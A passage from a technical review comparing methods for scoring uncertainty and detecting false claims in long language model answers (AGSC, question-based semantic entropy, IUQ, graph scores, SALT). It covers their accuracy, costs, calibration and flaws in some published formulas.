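4. It computes an uncertainty for each remaining unit as 1 minus the average ratio without neutral. A split sentence gets the average of its claims.
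5. It groups the units by theme, using their embeddings, and combines the uncertainties with weights based on the themes.

For example, one response about *Black Swan* ended by calling the film a layered, dark exploration of the pursuit of perfection. The other responses neither supported nor contradicted this opinion, so AGSC skipped it. AGSC did split the sentence about Aronofsky, separating the supported claim about directing from the doubtful one about writing.

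But a small gap doesn't always mean that a sentence is irrelevant. Suppose R0 had a fourth sample that, like R2, omitted the prize. One sample would then support the sentence about the prize, one would contradict it and two would omit its date. The average probabilities would be about 0.25 for entailment, 0.25 for contradiction and 0.5 for neutral. The gap would be 0, so AGSC would skip the sentence with the disputed year. It would also skip an invented detail that no sample mentioned. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the method can skip hallucinated content, but attribute this to mistakes by the entailment model, which makes none in these two examples.

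#### Accuracy and speed

Luo and colleagues tested AGSC on 500 biographies and on 380 prompts from LongFact, which covers 38 topics. The table shows the Pearson correlation between AGSC's uncertainty scores and FActScore for answers by GPT-4.1-mini, and the results of changing one part of the method at a time.

| Version | Biographies | LongFact |
|---|---|---|
| Complete method | −0.708 | −0.370 |
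| No skipping or splitting | −0.512 | −0.292 |
| Skipped sentences given an uncertainty of 0.5 | −0.540 | −0.201 |
| Neutral probability included with a weight of 0.5 | −0.564 | −0.198 |
| No theme weights | −0.679 | −0.204 |
| Each unit assigned to a single theme | −0.531 | −0.229 |

Skipping sentences that a sample left out worked better than giving them a middling uncertainty. This result may be compatible with the finding that omissions are a sign of false claims, because the two experiments tested different things. Luo and colleagues ranked whole answers, and none of their versions used the plain entailment score, which counts an omission as full uncertainty.

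Splitting every sentence with a language model is slow, and AGSC avoids most of that work. Neutral sentences made up 40% to 70% of the total, and about 30% to 50% of those needed splitting, or about 12% to 35% of all sentences. AGSC's total running time was about 60% lower than that of LUQ-Atomic, which splits every sentence.

AGSC also had stronger correlations than LUQ-Atomic for all three models on both datasets. On LongFact, however, its correlations were only −0.37 for GPT-4.1-mini, −0.29 for Qwen2.5-32B and −0.18 for Llama3-70B. Even the strongest accounts for about 14% of the variation in accuracy, so a user could not rely on such a score to decide which LongFact answers to trust.

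#### Two problems with the published formulas

The theme weights cancel out in the formula as printed. Let γₕₖ be the degree to which unit h belongs to theme k. These degrees add up to 1 for each unit. The weight of a theme is Mₖ/n, where Mₖ is the sum of γₕₖ over the n units of the audited response. The uncertainty of a theme is the average of U(h) weighted by γₕₖ. Combining the themes gives

U = Σₖ (Mₖ/n) · (1/Mₖ) · Σₕ γₕₖ U(h) = (1/n) Σₕ U(h) · Σₖ γₕₖ = (1/n) Σₕ U(h)

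The formula gives the plain average whatever the themes are, so removing the theme weights should change nothing. Yet removing them weakened the correlation on LongFact from −0.370 to −0.204. The code presumably does something that isn't in the formula, so the reported benefit of theme weights can't be attributed to the published method.

The second problem is the direction of the entailment test. The text describes the audited sentence as the premise and the sampled response as the hypothesis, which reverses the order LUQ uses. A single sentence almost never entails a whole response, so even fully supported sentences would look neutral. If the code also used this order, that could explain part of the high share of neutral sentences. The published examples fit the usual order better, so the mistake may be only in the description.

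### How reliably models detect omissions

All these scores rely on a model's ability to detect omissions. Two studies from 2026 tested this ability by comparing a text with its source, rather than comparing samples with each other.

In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied clinical notes that AI systems write from recorded consultations. They built 500 pairs of notes, each with a correct note and a copy containing one error. The error was a removed fact in 298 pairs and an added or altered fact in 202. A language model read the transcript and judged each note.

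The researchers tried eight versions of this judge and measured how often each rated the flawed note below the correct one, where guessing would score 0.5. The scores were 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts but only 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. Asking explicitly about missing information, or asking eight times and combining the results, helped only a little. These judges ran without extended reasoning, which may have lowered their scores. A judge from a second model family showed the same gap.

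Detection improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked whether each one was in the note. One system that did this in separate steps flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the correct notes. A single prompt with the same procedure flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% of the correct notes. Both still missed most omissions, especially when the note repeated the removed fact elsewhere in different words.

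This supports checking sampled responses claim by claim. A question like "Does R2 say when Lindqvist won the prize?" gives a model something specific to look for, unlike "What does R2 leave out?" The merged list of claims also gives the model specific things to look for when it checks what the audited response omits. But clinical notes and their transcripts differ much more in style than two biographies by the same model, so the error rates may not carry over.

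Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, tested whether a summary covers a given fact without searching the summary for it. They change the fact in the source document, for example from "nearly three quarters" of schools to "nearly two thirds", and measure how much less likely a language model finds the same summary:

Δ = ℓ(summary | original source) − ℓ(summary | changed source)

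Here ℓ is the average log-probability of the summary's tokens. If the summary states the fact, the change should make the summary less likely, so Δ should be large, whereas Δ should be near zero if the summary omits the fact.

The test used 80 pairs of meeting summaries, one with the fact and one without. Averaged over several changes to each fact, the method separated the summaries with the fact from those without it with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, depending on the model. An entailment model reached only 0.64, which is a reason for caution about support fractions, since they often depend on such a model to recognise omissions. But many of the omissions were subtle, such as "nearly three quarters" becoming "a large share", which is harder to detect than a missing sentence.

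The method is also sensitive to wording. When Karkehabadi and colleagues subtracted the effect of rephrasing the source, the score of a version that used one change per fact fell from 0.71–0.78 to 0.59–0.62. The method also requires token probabilities and a source document to edit. A biography written from a short prompt has no such document, so the method can't replace an entailment model there.

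## Asking a separate question about each claim

A method can avoid most omissions by asking the model about each claim directly instead of looking for the claim in other long responses. It turns the claim into a question, samples several short answers and compares them. The answers don't need to be aligned because they all address the same point, and comparison methods that fail on biographies work well on answers of a few words.

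For R0's doubtful claim, the question could be "In what year did Lindqvist win the Norell Prize?" Suppose the model answers 1958, 1961, 1958, 1963 and 1958. These answers form three groups with shares of 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5, so the semantic entropy is

SE = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.95

The maximum for five answers is ln 5, or about 1.61. R2 left out the prize, but here every sample gives a year unless the model declines to answer.

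This entropy depends only on the answers, so it would still be 0.95 if R0 had dated the prize to 1970. If all five answers were 1961, the entropy would be 0 and R0's claim of 1958 would look certain. Including the claim among the answers largely solves this problem. With the original five answers, the entropy is then 0.87 for a claim of 1958 and 1.24 for a claim of 1970. If all five answers are 1961 and the claim is 1958, it is 0.45 instead of 0.

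The question also assumes that Lindqvist won the prize. If she didn't, the model may still answer with a year. Checking the whole claim therefore takes at least one more question, such as "Which prize did Lindqvist win?"

### Several questions for each factoid

Farquhar and colleagues developed this approach for biographies. They rejected the simpler option of regenerating each sentence from the text before it, because one new sentence might describe the person's family and the next a profession. The sentences would then differ even if the model was sure of both facts. Their method has five steps:

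1. A language model splits the biography into factoids.
2. For each factoid, a language model writes two sets of three questions, using the preceding text as context. The prompt forbids yes-or-no questions and questions that contain specific facts from the factoid.
3. The model that wrote the biography answers each question three times in as few words as possible. Its prompt includes the text so far.
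4. An entailment model helps group the three answers and the original factoid by meaning, and the method computes their semantic entropy.
5. The average entropy over the six questions is the factoid's uncertainty.

The grouping rule is looser than two-way entailment, as it groups two texts if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. In an earlier test on single questions, two-way entailment separated "1998" from "1 October 1998" as the launch date of a television service, which made a correct answer look doubtful. The looser rule should group these dates together.

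Some omissions remain because GPT-4 often declined to answer. If more than half the answers to a question contained a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available", the method gave that question the maximum uncertainty.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on GPT-4's biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little detailed coverage. They judged 45 of the biographies' 150 factoids false. Semantic entropy had a substantially higher AUROC than two alternatives. In one, the researchers asked GPT-4 whether each factoid was likely to be true. In the other, they showed GPT-4 the new answers and asked ten times whether the original was true. The second alternative was slightly more accurate than semantic entropy, but only after both methods had discarded the most doubtful fifth of the factoids. However, with only 45 false factoids, an AUROC near 0.75 has a standard error of about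 0.05.

According to Farquhar and colleagues, most of the method's errors came from the questions, which were sometimes poorly targeted or missed an obvious part of the factoid. Asking six questions covers more of the factoid, but averaging their scores can hide a doubtful detail. Suppose the factoid is "Mara Lindqvist was a chemist who won the Norell Prize in 1958". Four questions ask about her profession or the name of the prize, and all their answers agree with the factoid. The other two ask for the year, and each gets three answers, one giving 1958 and the others giving two different wrong years. The entropy is 0 for the first four questions and 1.04 for the other two, so the average is 0.35, only a quarter of the maximum.

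### When a question has several correct answers

Inconsistent answers are a sign of error only if the question has one correct answer. Bouchard and colleagues argue that it is often impossible to write such a question for an atomic claim, such as "Katherine Ryan was an actor". The natural question, "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?", has several correct answers, because Ryan is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer. "Who worked as an actor?" has thousands of correct answers. "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" has only one, but the wording reveals it.

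Suppose the model answers the natural question with comedian, comedian, writer, actress and presenter. All five answers are true, but their entropy is 1.33, higher than the 0.95 for the disputed year of Lindqvist's prize.

A larger unit can avoid the problem. If the original sentence lists all five professions, the question "What professions did Katherine Ryan hold?" has only one correct answer, the complete list. But samples may list different professions, which brings back the problem of omissions.

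Bouchard and colleagues tested this approach with one question per claim and six answers per question. The table shows the AUROC for finding false claims with this approach and with checking each claim against whole sampled responses. Each figure is for the approach's best-performing score.

| Model | Biographies: whole responses | Biographies: questions | Science and geography: whole responses | Science and geography: questions |
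|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.794 | 0.654 | 0.671 | 0.590 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.755 | 0.644 | 0.669 | 0.557 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.774 | 0.623 | 0.718 | 0.582 |
| GPT-4o | 0.724 | 0.618 | 0.703 | 0.555 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.791 | 0.634 | 0.672 | 0.578 |

Asking separate questions did worse in every row, by 0.08 to 0.16. On science and geography, it also did worse than asking the model how confident it was in each claim, on a six-step scale from "no chance" to "almost certain".

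Bouchard and colleagues suggest that Farquhar's team got better results because factoids can contain several atomic claims. Bouchard's results for sentences support this explanation. When the team asked two questions per sentence, the scores were within about 0.05 of those from checking sentences against whole responses, for every model and both sets of prompts. But some of that improvement may come from asking a second question rather than from using a larger unit.

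The two methods also differ in what they compare. Farquhar's team includes the original factoid among the answers. In the formula used by Bouchard and colleagues, one answer to the question is compared with five others, but none is compared with the claim:

score = (1/5) Σⱼ similarity(answer₀, answerⱼ)

If R0 says 1958 and all six answers say 1961, the claim gets full confidence. Larger units alone would not fix this. Bouchard and colleagues didn't test factoids, so how much each difference matters is unknown.

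Asking questions worked better for ranking whole answers by accuracy. On science and geography, averaging non-contradiction between the short answers gave the highest correlation of any score for three of the five models, and came within 0.01 of the highest for the other two. One possible reason is that questions remove the effect of the mention rate, which may vary between subjects for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Averaging over dozens of claims may also reduce the noise from badly worded questions. On biographies, however, the same score did worse than average claim support for every model.

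### Adapting short-answer methods

*Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* compares three ways to apply short-answer methods to the claims in a long response. Each method takes a question and an answer and returns an uncertainty score:

- *Naive application* uses the original prompt as the question and the claim as the answer.
- *Question generation* writes a new question for the claim and uses the claim as the answer.
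- *Question–answer generation* also writes a new question, but has the model answer it again. If the new answer means the same as the claim, the method scores that answer. Otherwise, it gives the claim a high uncertainty.

Applying a method directly to each claim doesn't work for every method. Semantic entropy, for example, depends on the prompt and not on any particular answer, so it would give every claim in a biography the same score.

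Question–answer generation avoids ignoring the claim, but one unlucky answer can change the verdict. If the model says 1958 in three of five attempts, the claim about 1958 has a 40% chance of failing the first check. A claim that Katherine Ryan was an actor would fail whenever the new answer was "comedian", although both descriptions are true.

The researchers applied these strategies to answers by GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-8B, using 50 prompts for biographies and 50 from LongFact. They measured how well each score identified the claims to discard first. Question–answer generation generally did best, and naive application did worst. With few exceptions, averaging over five questions per claim was better than using one, which suggests the single question in the test by Bouchard and colleagues put questioning at a disadvantage. Even with these adaptations, the methods did noticeably worse on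 long responses than on short trivia answers.

### Lowering trust after an early mistake

A long response can be wrong from its first claim and still be coherent, because the model generates each sentence to fit the text before it. Fan, Duan and Xu (2026), in *IUQ*, try to detect this by combining the support fraction with separate questions. IUQ stands for interrogative uncertainty quantification, and it works as follows:

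1. The model writes five long responses, and the same model splits them into claims.
2. It writes up to three questions for each claim and answers each one several times in a separate session. GPT-4o's biographies produced 4,759 claims, 10,433 questions and 31,299 answers.
3. It estimates what percentage of the claim and the claims before it contradicts the answers. *Faithfulness*, F, is 1 minus the average of these estimates, so a claim that no answer contradicts has a faithfulness of 1.
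4. The method calculates a penalty for each claim from its own unfaithfulness and that of earlier claims.

The penalty for claim i is

W(i) = Σⱼ (1 − F(j)) exp(−λ(i − j)), summed over all claims j up to and including i

The constant λ controls how quickly the effect of an earlier claim fades. If the effect halves at each step, an opening claim with a faithfulness of 0.2 adds 0.8 to its own penalty, 0.4 to the second claim's and 0.2 to the third's.

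The final formula in the paper multiplies this penalty by the support fraction S and calls the result uncertainty:

U(i) = S(i) · W(i)

The formula can't be right as printed. It gives an uncertainty of 0 to a claim that no sampled response supports, and a higher uncertainty to a fully supported claim with the same penalty. Fan and colleagues explain that low faithfulness should reduce the trust a claim gains from support, but the formula doesn't do this. The code presumably combines support and faithfulness differently.

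#### Results and ablations

In the published tests, IUQ had a higher AUROC than the support fraction alone for all six models on both biographies and LongFact. IUQ averaged 0.864 on biographies and 0.740 on LongFact, compared with 0.833 and 0.723 for the support fraction. It also beat closeness centrality in 11 of the 12 comparisons. Fan and colleagues also tested a score based only on the token probabilities of the short answers. That score averaged 0.705 on biographies and 0.600 on LongFact, so the short answers worked better as a supplement to the long responses than as a replacement.

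The next table shows how the penalty on later claims affected average AUROCs for GPT-4o, Llama 3.3, Qwen2 and Gemma 3.

| Version | Biographies | LongFact |
|---|---|---|
| Support fraction alone | 0.825 | 0.717 |
| Contradiction check, no effect on later claims | 0.849 | 0.733 |
| Effect fades exponentially (IUQ) | 0.856 | 0.738 |
| Effect changes linearly | 0.835 | 0.731 |
| Effect never fades | 0.812 | 0.727 |

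Most of the gain came from checking whether the answers contradict the response. Letting an early mistake lower trust in later claims added only 0.005 to 0.007. When this effect never faded, the biography score fell below the score from support alone, probably because it also penalised true claims late in a response.

Fan and colleagues also compared the answers with the claims that came after the one in question, instead of those before it. This lowered the AUROC in 11 of 12 cases, which they take as evidence that models invent details to fit earlier text. But the reversed check also leaves out the claim itself, which the original check includes, and losing the most relevant claim could explain the drop. The reversed check still did at least as well as support alone in every case, so contradictions with later claims also carry some information.

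The percentage in step 3 may also make an error late in a response look more faithful than the same error at the start. If an answer contradicts only the last of 20 claims, the contradiction covers 5% of the text, whereas contradicting the first claim, when there is nothing else to compare, covers 100%.

### Asking with and without the earlier text

Fan and colleagues treat the answers from the separate session as the model's actual knowledge. Their example of Rory Byrne, an engineer and car designer, shows why this assumption may be too strong. Llama 3.3 wrote five biographies of Byrne, and three of them described an Irish architect. One of those three contained 11 claims, all false, including an invented firm and a landmark tower. Because the false biographies agreed with each other, the claim that Byrne was an Irish architect had a support fraction of 0.6.

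When asked separately for Byrne's profession, the model answered "architect" once and "civil engineer" twice. The claim's faithfulness was only 0.17, which correctly made it look doubtful. But none of the three answers was right, so the separate session showed only the model's uncertainty. The score was that low partly because the model rated "architect" as 50% contradictory to "Irish architect", which is questionable. Without that judgement, the faithfulness would have been 0.33.

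When asked separately what award Byrne had received, the model also named awards for architecture, so the mistaken identity had carried over into at least some of the separate answers. The claim about a fictitious award got a faithfulness of 0.72 because a person can win several awards, and naming a different one doesn't contradict the claim. The Katherine Ryan example had the same problem, but here it makes a false claim look reliable.

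Farquhar's team includes the earlier text with its questions. If that text describes Byrne as an architect, the model will probably answer later questions as if Byrne were one. Answers that still vary make the detail doubtful even within the story, but the whole story may be false even if the answers agree. Asking without the text can reveal a false story, but the model may then answer about a different person with the same name. Adding "the Irish architect" to identify Byrne would put the original mistake into the question.

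A model's short answers and long responses can therefore differ even when neither is a better guide to what it has learned. Across the models that Fan and colleagues compared, average faithfulness ranged from 0.68 to 0.93 on biographies and from 0.91 to 0.97 on LongFact. Direct contradictions were much less common on LongFact, though two answers can differ without contradicting each other.

These experiments don't show how much the separate session itself helps, because Fan and colleagues didn't ask the same questions with the earlier text included. Their method also draws about six or seven short answers per claim on top of the five long responses, so part of its advantage may come from the extra samples.

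## Choosing a method by accuracy and cost

Sampling dozens of short answers to check one long response is worthwhile only if it finds errors that a method using less computation misses. Bouchard and colleagues ran the main kinds of claim-level and sentence-level methods on the same responses, so their results are directly comparable. For each kind of method, the table gives the range of AUROCs across their five models, using the best-performing score for each model.

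| Method | Biographies | Science and geography |
|---|---|---|
| Claim against whole responses | 0.72–0.79 | 0.67–0.72 |
| Graph score | 0.73–0.80 | 0.66–0.72 |
| One question per claim | 0.62–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Model's stated confidence in each claim | 0.59–0.69 | 0.58–0.65 |
| Sentence against whole responses | 0.65–0.72 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Sentence against best-matching sentence | 0.62–0.70 | 0.57–0.67 |
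| Two questions per sentence | 0.65–0.69 | 0.55–0.63 |

Testing claims against whole responses had the highest AUROC in three of the ten combinations of model and prompt set. A graph score was highest in the other seven, by at most 0.01. Selection may explain part of that lead, because the graph row shows the best of five scores and the whole-response row shows the best of three. Testing claims against whole responses had the highest area under the precision–recall curve in all ten.

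No sentence-level method exceeded 0.716, which is below the lowest result for testing claims on biographies (0.724).

### The cost of each method

Most of the compute goes to model calls and entailment comparisons. Model calls generate text, such as sampled responses or lists of claims, while comparisons need only a small entailment model.

Suppose the audited response contains n = 25 claims and the method draws m = 10 samples. The merged list of claims from all responses then has about u = 75 entries, because in these experiments it was about three times as long as a single response's list. For separate questions, q = 1 is the number of questions per claim, and k = 5 is the number of answers to each question after the first.

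| Method | Comparisons | Additional model calls |
|---|---|---|
| Claim against whole response | mn = 10 × 25 = 250 | m + 1 = 11 |
| Claim against claim | mn² = 10 × 25² = 6,250 | 2m + 1 = 21 |
| Merged list with graph score | mu = 10 × 75 = 750 | 3m + 1 = 31 |
| One question per claim | kqn = 5 × 1 × 25 = 125 | ((1 + k)q + 1)n + 1 = 176 |

Testing claims against whole responses takes 11 calls, one to split the audited response into claims and ten for the samples. Comparing claims with claims also requires splitting the ten samples, which brings the total to 21. Building a merged list takes ten more calls, for a total of 31, because the samples' claims are added one response at a time. With separate questions, the model splits the response once, writes 25 questions and answers each six times, which takes 1 + 25 + 150 = 176 calls.

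Bouchard and colleagues give all the formulas except the call count for comparing claims with claims. Their summary of running costs lists 250 comparisons for separate questions instead of 125. That figure would fit ten further answers per question, but the experiment used five.

On one Nvidia T4, a modest graphics processor, 250 comparisons per prompt took about 2.5 hours for each combination of model and prompt set, or about 18 seconds per biography for a set of 500. At the same speed, 6,250 comparisons per prompt would take more than 60 hours for each combination, or about 26 days for all ten. Bouchard and colleagues left out claim-to-claim matching for this reason.

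The gap widens as responses get longer. With 50 claims, testing each claim against whole responses takes 500 comparisons and still 11 calls. Matching claims with claims takes 25,000 comparisons, and asking one question per claim takes 351 calls.

The table leaves out the cost of removing opinions, which takes one more call per claim if the model labels them individually, as in this experiment. It also doesn't account for the length of each call. A sampled biography has about 90 words and an answer to a question only a few, so the total number of tokens is a better measure of price than the number of calls.

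Fan and colleagues report that IUQ, which adds separate questions to the long samples, uses about 47% more tokens than the graph method. Its average AUROC was higher than the graph method's by 0.023 on biographies and 0.026 on LongFact. The support fraction takes less computation than either, and its AUROC was within 0.01 of the graph method's on both datasets and slightly higher on LongFact.

*Clustered Self-Assessment* (2026), which tests uncertainty scores on short answers and summaries, says that generating samples takes most of the computation and that the entailment model is lightweight. Sampling also takes most of the computation when a long response needs 250 comparisons, but this is less clear with 6,250. It is no longer true if a large language model judges entailment, as in the original graph method, because each comparison then requires another call to that model.

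### How many samples to draw

Drawing fewer samples is the easiest way to save money. Bouchard and colleagues tested claims against varying numbers of whole responses and found that increasing the number of samples from one to three raised the AUROC by about 0.05 to 0.07. Going beyond five usually added less than 0.01. With five samples, checking a 25-claim response takes 125 comparisons and six additional calls.

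These results are for entailment probabilities. Yes-or-no verdicts produce more ties and may need more samples. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, increasing the number of responses from five to ten raised the AUROC of simple counting by 0.02 to 0.03.

### Choosing a threshold

A high AUROC means that a score ranks claims well, not that it gives their chance of being true. *Expected calibration error* measures the difference. It sorts claims into bins by score and compares each bin's average score with the share of its claims that are correct:

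ECE = Σ_b (n_b/N) · |share correct in bin b − average score in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of claims in bin b, and N is the total number of claims. Testing claims against whole responses with the plain entailment score gave a calibration error of 0.10 to 0.15 on biographies and 0.14 to 0.17 on science and geography, so a score of 0.6 can't be read as a 60% chance that the claim is true.

Some graph scores had errors above 0.6, mostly because of their scale. PageRank divides a total of 1 among all the claims and responses in the graph, so a typical claim scores about 0.01, while about 70% of claims are correct. Rescaling the scores could fix the scale problem without changing the claims' ranking.

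A user needs a threshold to turn a score into a decision. Bouchard and colleagues had two sets of prompts, one on biographies and one on science and geography. Using Llama 4 Maverick's responses, they chose the threshold with the highest F1 score on one set and tested whether it worked on the other. For the method that tests claims against whole responses, F1 on biographies was 0.840 with a threshold chosen on biographies and 0.812 with one chosen on science and geography. They conclude that thresholds transfer well.

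But accepting every claim would do about as well. If a share a of the claims is correct, accepting all of them gives a precision of a and a recall of 1, so

F1 = 2a / (1 + a)

Accepting every claim gives an F1 of 0.814 on the biographies, where 68.6% of claims are correct. This is slightly above the result for the transferred threshold. On science and geography, accepting everything gives 0.847, compared with 0.844 for a threshold chosen on those same prompts. F1 gives so much weight to keeping true claims that the best threshold may remove almost nothing. For finding errors, it is better to choose a threshold by the accuracy required of the accepted claims, or by the number of claims a person has time to check.

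### From claim scores to one answer score

Ranking whole answers requires combining the claim scores into one number. Bouchard and colleagues compared the plain mean with the minimum, the geometric mean and a mean weighted by rank. R0's four claims have support fractions of 3/3, 2/3, 3/3 and 1/3, which give these results:

| Rule | Calculation | Score for R0 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (1 + 2/3 + 1 + 1/3) / 4 | 0.75 |
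| Geometric mean | (1 × 2/3 × 1 × 1/3)^(1/4) | 0.69 |
| Rank-weighted mean, weights 4, 3, 2, 1 from the lowest score | (4 × 1/3 + 3 × 2/3 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 1) / 10 | 0.63 |
| Minimum | 1/3 | 0.33 |

The weights in the third row are only an example. Across models and scores, the plain mean predicted an answer's accuracy best overall, though the geometric and rank-weighted means did better in about a fifth of cases. Using the minimum lowered the correlation with accuracy by 0.10 to 0.17 on average.

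The minimum did worst partly because accuracy here is an average, the share of claims that are correct. The minimum also depends on only one claim, which may be true but obscure. Suppose an answer has 18 true claims, each with a 10% chance of appearing in no sample. If these events are independent, there is an 85% chance that at least one true claim has no support, so most answers would score near 0 whatever their accuracy.

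The minimum suits someone who must not publish a single false statement. They may want to hold back any answer with one doubtful claim, even if this means reviewing many accurate answers.

### Rebuilding an answer from well-supported claims

Jiang and colleagues also use claim scores to edit an answer, which they call *uncertainty-aware decoding*. They remove the claims whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold and ask a language model to write the rest as a coherent paragraph. This takes one more model call than scoring alone.

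In a test on biographies of 180 people written by GPT-3.5, the rebuilt answers were up to 18% more accurate than ordinary answers with the same number of claims. When the required accuracy was 95%, using closeness centrality kept 70% more true claims than using the best competing score.

Bouchard and colleagues also found large gains with newer models. Removing the lower-scoring half of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies raised accuracy from 0.72 to about 0.90. Filtering claims by their support in whole responses generally raised accuracy the most, followed closely by filtering with graph scores. Scores from separate questions helped less.

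The filter that achieves this accuracy also removes many true claims. Of every 100 claims, about 72 were true before filtering. The filter kept 50, of which about 45 were true and 5 were false. It therefore removed about 23 of the 28 false claims, but also about 27 of the 72 true ones.

Accuracy alone doesn't show this loss. Jiang and colleagues give an answer with no claims an accuracy of 1, so they also report how many claims each answer contains. A single threshold for all answers may leave a well-known person's biography almost intact and reduce an obscure person's to a sentence or two.

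Removing a claim can also remove details that were not in doubt. If the threshold for R0 is a support fraction of 1/2, the rebuilt answer reads "Mara Lindqvist, a chemist, was born in Bergen in 1921." It omits the prize, although only the prize's year was in doubt. Splitting the prize and its year into separate claims before filtering would have kept the prize.

Readers of a rebuilt answer also can't see how uncertain it is, because they get a fluent paragraph with no sign that half the original claims are missing. The false claims that remain are the ones that scored high, such as misconceptions the model repeats in every sample. Bouchard and colleagues warn that readers may rely too much on such text, and their software also returns the original answer and the score of every claim, including the removed ones. Marking doubtful claims in the original answer would keep all the content but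 leave readers to decide what to believe.

### How far these results apply

The responses in the comparison averaged only 80 to 156 words, depending on the model and prompt set. Testing claims against whole responses should still have a low cost on longer text, but it may be less accurate.

The experiment also used only one entailment model, DeBERTa-large trained on a general collection of sentence pairs, and one sampling temperature. A stronger entailment model could change the ranking of methods. For example, matching single sentences might lose less accuracy if the model made fewer mistakes on unrelated pairs.

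The science and geography prompts leave out obscure subjects, on which models tend to make more mistakes. The scores and the grades also use the same splitter on both sets of prompts.

All five models have since been superseded. GPT-4o wrote the most accurate biographies of the five and had the lowest AUROC for testing claims against whole responses. On science and geography, it was again the most accurate but had the second-highest AUROC, so these results don't show that errors become harder to find as models improve. Tan and colleagues found that self-consistent errors make up a larger share of the errors in larger models, which is a stronger reason to retest these methods on current models.

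Results from different papers are also hard to compare. Closeness centrality reached an AUROC of up to 0.90 on biographies in tests by Jiang and colleagues, but 0.80 in the newer comparison, which used a different set of claims and a different judge of entailment.

Belikova and Rykov (2026) argue in *Mycelium* that such scores measure a detector and a benchmark together, including the rule for splitting responses into claims.

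Their experiment on highlighted errors shows how much the choice of metric matters. They treated one person's highlighting of false text as a prediction and compared it with other people's highlighting. The reference was first the text that most people had marked, then the text that anyone had marked. With this change, the same highlighting's score fell from 0.29 to 0.07 on a metric that requires identical boundaries, but rose from 0.41 to 0.75 on their own metric, which accepts a highlight that lies inside the reference.

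### Long answers with exact solutions

Another way to test uncertainty scores is to use long answers that a program can grade exactly. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* introduces SALT, a benchmark for this. Its six main tasks include multiplying matrices, predicting a program's output, translating DNA sequences by a fixed rule and listing all the words of one category in a passage. A program generates each problem along with its only correct answer, so no person or language model has to grade the answers.

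#### Grading errors and AUROC

Grading errors make a good score look worse. If the test has equal numbers of correct and incorrect units and a share ε of the labels is wrong at random, a true AUROC of A becomes approximately

measured AUROC = A − ε(2A − 1)

If 10% of labels were wrong, a perfect score would have a measured AUROC of 0.90, and a score with a true AUROC of 0.86 would have a measured AUROC of 0.79. The two graders in Bouchard and colleagues' comparison disagreed on about 8% to 11% of claims, so the best methods may be somewhat better than they appear.

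Random errors shrink the differences between methods without changing their ranking, but errors that depend on something the score also measures can change it. Length had this effect in Santilli and colleagues' tests on short answers.

#### Finding errors within one answer

SALT tests token probabilities and stated confidence across more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. The results show that small units are hard to rank. Scores separated correct lines, such as rows of a matrix, from incorrect ones better than they separated correct single entries from incorrect ones. Within individual answers, many models' AUROCs for single entries were between 0.45 and 0.7. SALT didn't test agreement between samples, so the results don't show how well that would work.

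The restriction to individual answers matters because an AUROC that pools claims from many answers can be high even if the score can't find errors within any of them. Suppose a famous person's biography has nine true claims and one false one, each with a support of 0.9. An obscure person's biography has three true claims and seven false ones, each with a support of 0.3. The pooled AUROC is 0.81, although within each biography the score is no better than guessing.

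Bouchard and colleagues give one AUROC for each model and prompt set, apparently by pooling claims in this way. Part of their AUROC of 0.72 to 0.79 on biographies may therefore come from separating familiar people from obscure ones. Someone who wants to find the errors in a particular biography should also compute the AUROC within each biography and average the results.

#### Reasoning and earlier mistakes

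Models trained to reason before answering were more accurate on SALT than matching models without this training, but their confidence scores ranked correct units above incorrect ones less reliably. The size of this decline is unclear, because the main results show a 23% relative drop in AUROC while a more detailed analysis shows a median of about 5%. Sampling may be affected differently, and the two Gemini models in the claim-level comparison, which reason by default, showed no obvious loss.

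Mistakes also tended to lead to more mistakes. When 15% of the entries so far were wrong, the next one was correct only about half the time. To test whether earlier mistakes caused later ones, the researchers edited earlier entries in DNA answers and had the model regenerate a later one. Adding errors lowered that entry's accuracy at least twice as much as correcting errors raised it. Accuracy across the whole preceding answer had about twice the effect of accuracy in the last ten entries.

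This supports IUQ's assumption that an early mistake should lower trust in later claims. But in IUQ's tests, a penalty that never faded worked worst, so the long-lasting effect in DNA sequences may not apply to biographies.

#### Matching by position or by sequence

SALT normally compares units by position, so a single missing unit can make every later one count as wrong. The researchers also tried the Needleman–Wunsch algorithm, which can skip units in either sequence. In their version, each identical pair scores 1, while mismatches and gaps score 0, so the algorithm finds the longest series of matches that appear in the same order in both sequences.

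Suppose the correct answer is 1, 1, 1, 1, 3 and the model writes 1, 3. Comparison by position finds one match, so precision is 1/2 and recall is 1/5. Flexible alignment also matches the two 3s, which raises precision to 2/2 and recall to 2/5. The paper reports a precision of 40% for the aligned case, but by its own definition precision is 100%, because both generated numbers have a match.

Flexible alignment raised measured precision on all the tasks, especially the logic problems. The researchers still preferred comparison by position because a correct number in the wrong place in a matrix is an error, but that reason doesn't apply to biographies.

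Matching entries by position may also explain part of the difficulty of ranking them individually. In the word-listing task, a missed word shifts all the later ones, so words that belong in the list count as errors. The gap between ranking lines and ranking entries was larger in this task than in DNA translation. Exact grading removes the judge's mistakes, but the result still depends on how the benchmark aligns the answers.

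### A decision procedure

Sampling is most useful when no trusted source is available. Where one exists, checking against it can also find errors that the model repeats across samples. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) tested AI agents that look up court opinions to verify legal text. GPT-5 found more than 80% of misquotations and misrepresented content, while weaker models found about half. About a fifth of the opinions that the agents retrieved had no usable text or lacked page information, so some claims may be impossible to check even with access to a source.

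For a long answer from a language model, the evidence supports the following procedure:

1. If a reliable source covers the subject, check the claims against it. Use sampling for claims that the source doesn't cover.
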